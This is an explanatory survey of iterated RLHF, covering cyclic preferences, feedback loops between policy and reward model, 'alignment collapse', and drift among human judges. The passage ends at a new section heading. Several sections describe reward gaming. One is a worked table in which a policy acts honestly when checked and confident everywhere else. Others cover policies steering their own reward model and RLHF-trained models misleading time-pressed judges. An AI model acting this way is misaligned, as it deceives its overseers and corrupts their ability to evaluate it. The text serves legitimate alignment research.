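Some methods drop the single score and reward a response for beating others. One of these, Nash learning from human feedback, by Munos and colleagues, uses a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a judge prefers the first. With unlimited data and enough capacity, this model learns the true probability for every pair, including pairs that form a cycle, and these probabilities do not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Retraining the model on new responses can therefore improve its estimates without changing the probabilities it is meant to learn.

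Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response the judge prefers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the four-group example, this policy always gives A. In a symmetric three-way cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. Social choice theorists have studied this solution, which they call a maximal lottery, since the 1960s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose using it to replace the Borda-like ranking in standard RLHF, because they argue that a mixture represents disagreement more faithfully than an arbitrary winner.

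Halpern and colleagues give another argument for the Nash equilibrium. Comparisons show which response a judge prefers, but not how much the judge benefits from it, so any method can produce a policy with a lower average benefit than the best policy. The shortfall can be measured as the ratio of the best policy's average benefit to that of the policy produced. When judges' choices closely track their benefits, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as large for standard RLHF without a KL penalty as for the Nash equilibrium. Any method that uses one comparison per judge can improve on the equilibrium's worst case only slightly, if at all.

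Win rate and average score can rank policies differently even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20, where a policy can give the best response only if it gives the worst one twice as often. A policy that does this has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle response averages only 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. This happens because raising a response's score always raises the average, but the chance of winning a comparison can't go above 100%.

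In Nash learning, the preference model stays the same and the opponent changes. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show how much depends on this. They start from Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its original, offline form, IPO in effect rewards each response with its win rate against whichever fixed policy $\mu$ generated the data. The best policy is

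$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$$

This is the usual solution under a KL penalty, with a fixed win rate as the score. The online version samples both responses from the current policy, and training stops only at a policy that satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta}$$

The policy now appears on both sides of the comparison. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the solution is the Nash equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty for each player, and that the average update is the same as in self-play, where a policy trains against a copy of itself.

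They also examined an online version of Direct Preference Optimisation, a similar method based on the Bradley-Terry model. If that model fits the preferences, the ordinary RLHF solution is also a stationary point of the online version, so training on the policy's own samples need not change the final policy.

### When training goes in circles

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The policy gives A 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. C, which beats the common response, has a win rate of

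$$0.8\times0.7+0.1\times0.3+0.1\times0.5=0.64$$

A's win rate is 0.50 and B's is 0.36, so training raises C's share. Once C has an 80% share and the others have 10% each, B's win rate is 0.64 and C's is 0.50. Training then raises B's share, and later A's again. The policy's average win rate against itself stays at 0.5 throughout. Replacing the win rate with a retrained Bradley-Terry reward would not avoid the problem, because an unrestricted reward model ranks the three responses in the same order as their win rates.

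Without a KL penalty, and with very small steps, the policy circles the equal mixture forever, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method by Swamy and colleagues. The average of all the policies produced during training approaches the Nash equilibrium, while the current policy keeps cycling around it. To use the average, developers would have to store and run many past versions of a large model.

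A KL penalty with a fixed reference changes this. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi^*$. Under the replicator equation, the policy's distance from that equilibrium follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)=-\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)\big]$$

when the reward is the win rate minus the penalty. (This follows from the equilibrium condition and the fact that one player's win is the other's loss.) The right-hand side is negative until the policy reaches $\pi^*$, so the policy spirals inwards. Closeness to the equilibrium is then a fixed function of the policy that rises throughout training, even though the preferences are cyclic and the reward of every response keeps changing. In the terms used earlier, training has a fixed policy objective without a fixed score. With $\beta$ at zero and an equilibrium that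 uses all the responses, the distance stays constant, which gives the closed loop.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium. Judges alone would give A, B and C equal shares. If the reference gives them shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the penalised equilibrium is about 58/8/34 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 34/30/37 when $\beta$ is 0.01. A strong penalty therefore makes training settle more quickly, but on a policy that depends more on the reference model and less on the judges.

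#### Step size and resets

Real training takes finite steps, which can undo the effect of the penalty. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and gradually reduces the step size. After $T$ steps its distance from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

This guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 80,000 steps when $\beta$ is 0.1, and after about 8 million when $\beta$ is 0.01. The proof, like the earlier results on the replicator equation, assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model.

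Online RLHF in rounds takes very large steps, because the reward stays frozen while the policy trains against it. Suppose that in each round of the cyclic example, developers measure the win rates once and then train the policy to the optimum for those rates, always with the 80/10/10 policy as the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy oscillates before settling at 58/8/34. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it gives C nearly 100% of the time after the first round, B after the second and A after the third, then repeats the cycle. It fails to reach the penalised game's equilibrium only because the steps are too large, since smaller steps would leave the preferences and the equilibrium unchanged.

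Resetting the reference can also help or hurt, depending on when developers do it. Wang and colleagues wanted to reach the equilibrium of the judges' preferences without the penalty's distortion. Their method trains the policy until it reaches the penalised equilibrium, then uses that equilibrium as the new reference. They prove that each reset brings the policy closer to the unpenalised equilibrium. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the distance from the equal mixture falls from 0.51 at the start to 0.30 at the first equilibrium and 0.14 at the second.

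Suppose developers reset the reference after every round in which the win rates were frozen. The first round takes the policy to 65/2/33 and increases the distance from 0.51 to 0.72. The second increases it to 1.14. The penalty now limits only how far the policy moves in each round, and nothing pulls it back to a fixed point. Gauthier and colleagues note that some practical iterative methods penalise movement from the previous round's policy, so cyclic preferences could plausibly produce cyclic training in this way.

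Keeping old comparisons probably dampens the cycle. A reward model trained on pooled data roughly compares each response with a mixture of past policies, which changes more slowly than the latest policy. This resembles fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best response to the average of the earlier ones. Munos and colleagues note that this average converges to the equilibrium in games like this one. As with self-play, the latest policy may still not settle.

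### Comparing against a fixed set of responses

Developers can avoid the reward's dependence on the policy by choosing the opponents once and never changing them. Each response then has a fixed score even if preferences are cyclic, as long as the judges don't change. In the cyclic example, if the opponents are fixed at 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, C always earns 0.64.

The method requires using the measured win rate itself as the reward. If developers instead retrain a Bradley-Terry reward model on comparisons between new responses and the fixed set, the scores of the fixed responses still depend on which new responses they are compared with. The order of the new responses stays the same, because it follows their win rates against the fixed set, but the gaps between their scores can change.

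When the opponents are fixed, the choice of opponents helps determine the result. In the four-group example, a comparison set with equal shares makes B the best response permanently, although 60% of judges prefer A to B. If C makes up only 10% of the set, A is the best response. In the cyclic example, the policy eventually favours C, although 70% of judges prefer B to C. The objective no longer changes, but it depends partly on an early choice of comparison set, which the judges did not make.

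A fixed set also becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once nearly every response beats the old ones, a good response and an excellent one may score 0.97 and 0.99, and judges will need many comparisons to tell them apart. A text summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained one policy only to beat the starting model and another through self-play, and used a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The first policy won just 21% of comparisons against the second. It also beat the starting model less often, 94.3% of the time compared with 98.3% for self-play. Training against the starting model should have given the first policy an advantage on that measure, so some of the difference probably comes from how well training worked, and the researchers say that they did not tune each method's settings.

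The best policies in their comparison trained against opponents between these extremes. The strongest used a mixture weighted seven eighths towards the current policy and one eighth towards the starting model, and it beat the self-play policy 59% of the time. Such a mixture keeps the opponents challenging and makes them change more slowly, but win rates against it still depend on the policy.

The remedy for near-duplicates that Halpern and colleagues describe works on a similar principle but needs no fixed list of opponents. Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. A hundred paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight that a single version would have. This makes the reward depend less on how often the policy repeats itself, but developers have to choose how to measure how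 similar two texts are. If the measure mostly reflects wording, two short answers with opposite meanings could count as near-duplicates.

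## Can a policy steer the reward model that will judge it, and does the loop settle?

When a policy's outputs become the data for the next reward model, training the policy changes both its responses and the scores that responses will get after the reward model is retrained. Standard methods account only for the first effect. How much this omission matters depends on whether repeated retraining converges, and whether it converges to a good result.

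### Stable models and optimal models

Statisticians study this kind of loop as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, when a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In online RLHF, the reward model corresponds to the bank's model because it shapes the policy whose responses supply its next training data.

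A model is performatively stable if it fits the data that result from its use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on those data is no higher than any other model's error would be on the data that result from that other model's use.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin-tossing example to show that stable and optimal predictions can differ, and the same calculation applies to a bank predicting loan defaults. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default if the bank predicted 50%, and every 10 points the bank adds to its prediction raises the default rate by 2 points. A prediction of 75% is stable, because 75% of the group then default. The optimal prediction is 83%, although only 77% would then default. Predicting 83% instead of 75% lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, because the higher prediction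 causes more defaults, and outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%.

### When does retraining settle?

The simplest version of the loop has a single estimate, and each round of retraining replaces it according to

$$x_{\text{new}} = 1+\varepsilon\,x_{\text{old}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the best-fitting estimate responds to the estimate in use. The stable estimate is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

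| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| $\varepsilon=-1.5$ | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 |
| $\varepsilon=-1.5$, all old data kept | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the estimate settles at 2. With $\varepsilon$ at −1.5, a stable estimate still exists at 0.4, but each round overshoots it by more than the last. In the third row, $\varepsilon$ is also −1.5, but developers fit each new estimate to the pooled data from every round, and the estimate settles quickly. If $\varepsilon$ is +1.5, errors reinforce themselves, and pooling only slows their growth.

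Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with many parameters. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, state the condition as $\rho<1$, where

$$\rho=\frac{L\,s}{c}$$

Here $L$ is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, $s$ is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit, and $c$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\rho$. In the one-line example, $\rho$ is the absolute value of $\varepsilon$.

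Wolf and colleagues note in an appendix that iterated RLHF fits this framework but generally fails the condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change a policy trained with PPO. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and a new reward model scores the first 0.001 points above the second, where the old one scored it 0.001 below. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy's share of the first response rises by 0.05 percentage points. With a weight of 0.0001, the value in their experiments, it rises from almost zero to almost 100%. PPO would not reach that policy in 6,000 steps, but it would move toward it.

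The framework also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption is reasonable if developers restart the policy from the original language model each round, since the policy then depends only on the latest reward model. If they continue training the previous policy, its responses also depend on earlier reward models.

The loop may still settle if the condition fails. The condition matters only when the target reward depends on the policy. Otherwise $\varepsilon$ is zero and, with enough data, retraining settles after one round, however sharply the policy reacts.

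### Mixtures and weaker conditions

Some loops have no stable model. Suppose the average of the data is 1 when the estimate is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No estimate equals the average it produces, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo point out that jumps like this occur whenever people act on a threshold, such as doctors who treat every patient above a certain predicted risk. In RLHF, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response would also jump when the scores of two responses cross.

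Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models. Developers pick one model at random each time, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. In the example, using 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half is very nearly stable. Farina and Perdomo had already shown that stable mixtures exist however sharply the data respond. Their new paper reduces the number of models developers have to try from a power of $1/\delta$ to roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error and $d$ is the number of parameters. They also prove that when $\rho$ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a suitable mixture gives a single stable model. For larger $\rho$, they cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game,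 for which nobody knows a fast method.

These results offer little practical help with reward models. With 70 million parameters, the new bound is on the order of tens of millions of rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran only four rounds. The proofs also require a convex loss, which a neural network does not have. Even a stable predictor can be inaccurate. The mixture in the example always predicts about 0.5, although the answer is always 0 or 1.

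*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies a closer match to online RLHF, in which the policy changes both its own rewards and how its environment responds to its actions. Mandal calls a mixture of policies globally stable if no single policy would have earned more in the environments that the mixture produces. Changes in the rewards, however abrupt, do not prevent online learning from finding such a mixture, but changes in how the environment responds can. This obstacle is absent when the exchange ends after one response to a prompt, because nothing follows the response. This agrees with the earlier result for cyclic preferences, where the average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium even if the latest policy keeps cycling. The obstacle could return in long conversations if the model's general habits change how users answer the same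 message.

A stable policy can also fall well short of the optimal one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that this gap need not shrink to zero. It gives an algorithm that reaches the optimum if a bonus for varied behaviour is strong enough relative to the environment's response. The algorithm makes small changes to the policy and measures the reward each version earns in the environment it creates. In online RLHF, each measurement would require collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, so the method would be very expensive.

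### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues describe iterative RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's outputs. The function $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$ from the first section gives each policy the penalised reward it would earn under its own retrained reward model. Its gradient has two parts:

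$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first part of the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy would change its reward by changing the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that following both parts is equivalent to ordinary training with a bonus added to each response's score. The bonus is how much the policy's average reward after retraining would rise if that response became slightly more common.

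The paragraph-counting reward model shows what the bonus does. Suppose judges now rate each answer, giving 2 points to a one-paragraph answer, 4 to a two-paragraph answer and 1 to a three-paragraph answer. Developers fit the model's points per paragraph by minimising the squared error. The fit is 2 points per paragraph if the policy writes only two-paragraph answers, but a third of a point if it writes only three-paragraph answers.

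| Paragraphs | True rating | Score, two-paragraph policy | Score plus bonus | Score, three-paragraph policy | Score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Here the bonus is proportional to the true rating minus the score, so it lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. Ordinary training, without the bonus, moves the two-paragraph policy towards three paragraphs, which score 6. Retraining the reward model then cuts the points per paragraph, but they stay positive, so the longest answers still score highest. The reward model now rates the policy's answers correctly, and further retraining changes nothing. The loop has settled on the worst of the three answers. With the bonus, the two-paragraph policy would have stayed at two paragraphs, and the three-paragraph policy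 would move back to two.

If we leave out the KL penalty, $F$ falls from 4 to 1 as ordinary training goes from two paragraphs to three, so this training does not increase $F$. Average length rises throughout because the points per paragraph are always positive. Training in this example therefore has a fixed policy objective, length, although nobody chose it.

The bonus also depends on information that the policy's own data may not contain. The three-paragraph policy gets a bonus for two-paragraph answers only because judges would rate them 4, but no judge has seen a two-paragraph answer.

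### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring the steering term causes what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses fails to fix the errors that matter. Even if retraining corrects those scores, the policy may already have moved to other responses that the new reward model has not learned to score.

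Their simplest simulation treats responses as points in a 50-dimensional space. Only three dimensions affect true quality, which has a single peak of 10. The reward model is linear, so it can represent a direction of improvement but not a peak. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the irrelevant dimensions, and true quality dropped. For an idealised version, the researchers prove that the policy stays on the line set by the reward model's starting direction and settles beyond the best point on that line. With their simulation's settings and no weight decay, even a reward model that initially points straight at the peak leads to a policy with a quality of about 5. The reward model predicts that quality correctly, as it did for the three-paragraph answers.

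#### Ten dimensions

In the main simulation, responses had ten dimensions, and the reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model then trained on the latest 50 responses, five of them new. The standard policy first approached the best response and then drifted away from it. A policy trained with a simplified steering bonus, which the researchers call foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), reached the best response. The result held across five random seeds.

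The researchers then varied the standard setup without adding FPO. A reward model with two layers of 256 units almost eliminated the collapse. Increasing the number of stored responses from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent it, but the standard policy approached the best response when all responses were kept (about 20,000 by the end, at five new ones per iteration). Foresight is therefore not the only way to prevent the collapse, and a developer might find a larger reward model or archive much easier to arrange.

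The derivation of the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during the simulation, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction every time. Their simplified bonus still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. That supports the simplification in this small network, but the proof's assumption still fails, and without strong convexity the follower's response may not be unique.

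#### A language model

The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt and was then trained on one of them. Standard training used the response with the highest score from the reward model, while FPO added its bonus to the scores before the selection. One version of FPO calculated the bonus from the labelling model's own preferences. The other, lookahead, estimated it from how the reward model's scores had changed in its latest update.

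The test used all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, with another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge.

| Comparison with standard training | FPO wins | Standard wins | Ties | FPO win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first comparison doesn't cleanly test foresight, because that version of FPO used the labelling model on all eight candidates before choosing one, while standard training used it only to label the response already chosen. A developer with accurate labels for every candidate could simply train on the best one.

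The labels are also unusual because they came from a frozen copy of the starting model, whose "preference" for a response depended on the probability it assigned to the text. FPO with these labels therefore favours responses that the starting model would have been likely to write, much as a KL penalty would. The reported comparisons include only the three trained models, so they do not show whether FPO improved on the starting model or only preserved more of it. In several sample answers, the FPO model declined to give information, which may have helped it with a judge instructed to penalise confident false claims.

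Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it chose its responses without extra labels. Its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. The p-value accounts for random variation in the questions but not in the training, and each method was trained only once. The bonus had the right sign for about 93% of candidates, so the method seems to estimate what it is meant to. Whether this improves larger models is still unknown. The researchers also trained only the reward model's final layer, a severe restriction under which their simulations suggest collapse is most likely.

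### When does foresight correct errors, and when does it reward manipulation?

A policy trained to anticipate its effect on the next reward model has an incentive to make that model score generously, even if that makes it less accurate. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a policy corrects itself, but they also note that the full steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them.

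Foresight is safe under some conditions. Suppose judges give accurate numerical ratings, developers train the reward model only on the current policy's outputs, and the model can add a constant to all its scores. Minimising the squared error then makes the average error on those outputs zero, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average reward after retraining therefore equals its average true rating, even if the reward model is far too simple to score individual responses correctly. $F$ is then true quality minus the KL penalty, so the policy can raise $F$ only by giving better answers or staying closer to the reference.

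This no longer holds if the policy earns reward on answers that judges do not check. Suppose judges check 10% of questions, the policy can identify which ones, and half of all questions are easy. A confident answer is worth 1 on an easy question and −0.5 on a hard one, while a hedged answer is worth 0.4 on either. The reward model detects only tone, and gives each answer the average value of the checked answers with the same tone.

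| Behaviour | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged everywhere | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Confident on easy questions, hedged on hard ones | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same when checked, confident everywhere else | 0.97 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the policy's good answers to the checked questions lead to a score of 1 for the confident tone, and the policy receives that score on all other questions. A fully foresighted policy would choose this behaviour. If judges checked a random sample that the policy could not recognise, it would choose the behaviour in the second row instead.

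Short-sighted training cannot sustain the behaviour in the last row. When the reward model scores confident answers at 1 and hedged ones at 0.4, this training also moves the policy towards confident answers on the hard questions that judges check. The next reward model scores confident answers at 0.25, so training moves the policy back towards hedging. A policy whose tone doesn't initially depend on the question settles on hedging everywhere, which is honest but worse than the second row. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues argue for short-sightedness because it can remove a learner's incentive to shift its own data.

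The protection covers only what each update rewards. Suppose developers run ten versions of a policy for many rounds and keep the one with the highest final reward. Although each version's training is short-sighted, the final selection favours any version that happened to push its reward model towards giving higher scores.

#### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what a learning process needs for an agent's foresight to do no harm. An agent cannot rig the process if none of its actions changes, on average, the reward function it should expect to end up with. It cannot influence the process if the outcome depends only on facts its actions do not affect. The second requirement is stricter. If an agent could trigger a fair coin toss between two reward functions, it could not shift the average, but the result would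 depend on the coin rather than on what people want.

With fixed judges and unlimited data, online RLHF meets both requirements if the target reward does not depend on the policy. The four-group example from the previous section meets neither. There, C's share of the samples determines whether A or B scores higher, so a policy could keep B's score above A's by continuing to produce C, a response that hardly any judge ranks first. Ordinary training does not favor this strategy, but foresighted training would if a higher score for B raised the policy's average reward.

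The safety argument above also depends on numerical ratings. Bradley-Terry reward models are trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores, not their average, so a foresighted policy's average reward may not match any true average. And if judges can be fooled, the argument guarantees only that foresight raises the ratings they give.

The tested version of FPO is less exposed to these problems than the theory behind it. The full steering term measures a response's effect on the scores of everything the policy writes, including answers that judges never see, and the manipulation in the table works through that effect. The simplified bonus measures only how training on a response would change that response's own score. With accurate labels, it always penalises overrated responses and favours underrated ones. The experiments therefore test a local correction for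 known errors and provide little evidence about how a policy trained on the full term would behave.

### Why does retraining help in some experiments and not in others?

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank over four rounds of retraining, while Gauthier and colleagues found that thousands of small updates could lead a policy away from the best response. Much of the difference comes from how much old data the developers keep and whether they restart the policy in each round.

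| | Policy restarts each round | Policy continues |
|---|---|---|
| All old data kept | Wolf and colleagues: best results | Gauthier and colleagues, ten dimensions: approaches the best response |
| Only some data kept | Wolf and colleagues: improves on the first round | Wolf and colleagues: no recovery after overoptimisation; Gauthier and colleagues: collapse |

The clear failures are all in the bottom right. In these experiments, either keeping all the data or restarting the policy was enough to avoid them. Training on old data makes the reward model change more slowly and preserves what it learned about responses the policy no longer gives. Restarting the policy makes it produce those responses again, so even a reward model trained only on recent data gets evidence about them.

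A third way to avoid collapse is to use a more capable reward model. The network with 256 units per layer largely avoided collapse even though the policy continued and only 50 responses were stored. Larger reward models also helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most of all with methods that had done worse. In terms of the one-line example, a more capable model brings $\varepsilon$ closer to zero, because its best fit depends less on which responses it is trained on.

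The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Wolf and colleagues used a language model as the policy and collected 1,000 new comparisons in each round, while the ten-dimensional simulation used five new ratings per update. Wolf and colleagues did not test a continuing policy with all the old data, so the evidence for the top right of the table comes only from the simulation. Testing that combination with a language model would be a useful check, since restarting discards whatever the policy has learned.

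Anthropic's 2022 schedule, which used new policies and pooled data, belongs in the top left of the table. DeepSeekMath's schedule, which used little old data, is closer to the bottom right. DeepSeekMath's results still improved in the second round, but two rounds are too few to reveal a slow drift like the one in the simulation.

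## Do the judges change with the model they judge?

In most of the examples and experiments so far, the judges stayed the same. The four groups kept their rankings of A, B and C, and Wolf and colleagues' gold model could not change. Human judges can change, and the policy they judge may be part of the reason.

Labels can depend on the policy even if people's preferences stay the same. To help tell whether preferences have changed, developers can show judges an old pair of responses again, and they can give judges more time and information.

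| What happens | An old pair, shown again | More time and information | What has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' standards shift with what they have seen | Judges may split differently | Does not restore the old split | The standard |
| Responses become more alike | Same split | Helps if judges were missing real differences | Only the measurement |
| Responses become more persuasive | Same mistake | Corrects the mistake | Only the measurement |
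| Using the model changes what people want | Users may choose differently | Does not restore the old choice | The standard |

### Standards that shift with exposure

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. The model's default task was to pick out the named entities, such as people and companies, in 100 tweets.

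Grading the outputs changed the criteria the practitioners used to grade them, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

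Adding a criterion may only reveal a standard the person already held, in which case the measurement has improved. Relaxing "all" to "most" looks more like a change in the standard. The change depends on the policy, because the practitioners would have had little reason to relax the rule if the model had extracted only proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. The study can't establish that, since it observed only nine people for one session each, and nobody trained a model on the grades. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how large it is or how long it lasts.

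In a much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of models from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions never changed. Voters' absolute verdicts became harsher over time, but their relative verdicts held steady. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat.

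The same voters became harsher about the same pairs of models, so a change in who votes cannot explain the result. Voters who joined later were already harsher at their first recorded vote, which suggests that experience outside the site matters too. These checks don't by themselves rule out a change in what voters ask.

For reward models trained on comparisons, this is reassuring, because a higher bar for every answer leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. A higher bar does matter for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a user approves of a response with score $r$ with probability

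$$P(\text{thumbs up})=\sigma(r-\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the user's bar. An old response with a score of 1, rated when the bar was 0, gets a thumbs up 73% of the time. A better response with a score of 1.5, rated after the bar has risen to 1, gets one only 62% of the time. If developers pool the two batches without allowing for the change, the worse response looks better. Keeping old data helped in the experiments with a fixed judge, but here it would introduce an error.

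People's tastes in particular kinds of response could also change while their ranking of models stays the same. For instance, they might tire of headings and bullet points without changing their minds about which of two models is stronger overall.

### When responses become more alike

Responses become harder for judges to tell apart as they grow more alike, which may partly explain why Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on newer policies' responses. In this case the judges' standard hasn't changed, but measuring it takes many more labels.

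If one response leads another by 0.69 points, judges prefer it two thirds of the time, and about 32 comparisons are enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50%. If the lead is only 0.1 points, the rate drops to 52.5%, and the same confidence takes about 1,600 comparisons.

Suppose judges also slightly prefer longer answers, by 0.12 points. That is enough to overturn a lead of 0.1, but not one of 0.69. As a policy improves, later labels can therefore depend more on the judges' quirks, even if those quirks were there from the start.

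Length is a realistic example. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators assessed language models' answers over three rounds. They tended to judge dense answers with many references to be better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They still disagreed with one another after the researchers simplified the task.

### Persuasive mistakes

Judges short of time can approve wrong answers, and RLHF rewards whatever they approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

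For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

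| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, and in the first setting the judges ended up less accurate than random guessing. Their judgments had become less accurate even though they had not lowered their standards. They were trying to find the correct answer, earned more when they did, and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones.

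Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the code cut each one to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

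Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model and gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it write an argument for its answer before giving it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problems.

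*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates judges who have no time to read it.

The human results remain good evidence of what can happen when a policy trains against a judge that can't check the policy's claims. But they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally try to give the reward model the information it needs. The problem could return on tasks that are too long or difficult for any available judge to check.

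Both studies also trained against a fixed reward, so neither tested what happens when labels from the misled judges are used to train the next reward model, as they would be in online RLHF. That reward model could then score the misleading style even higher.

### Training on users' feedback

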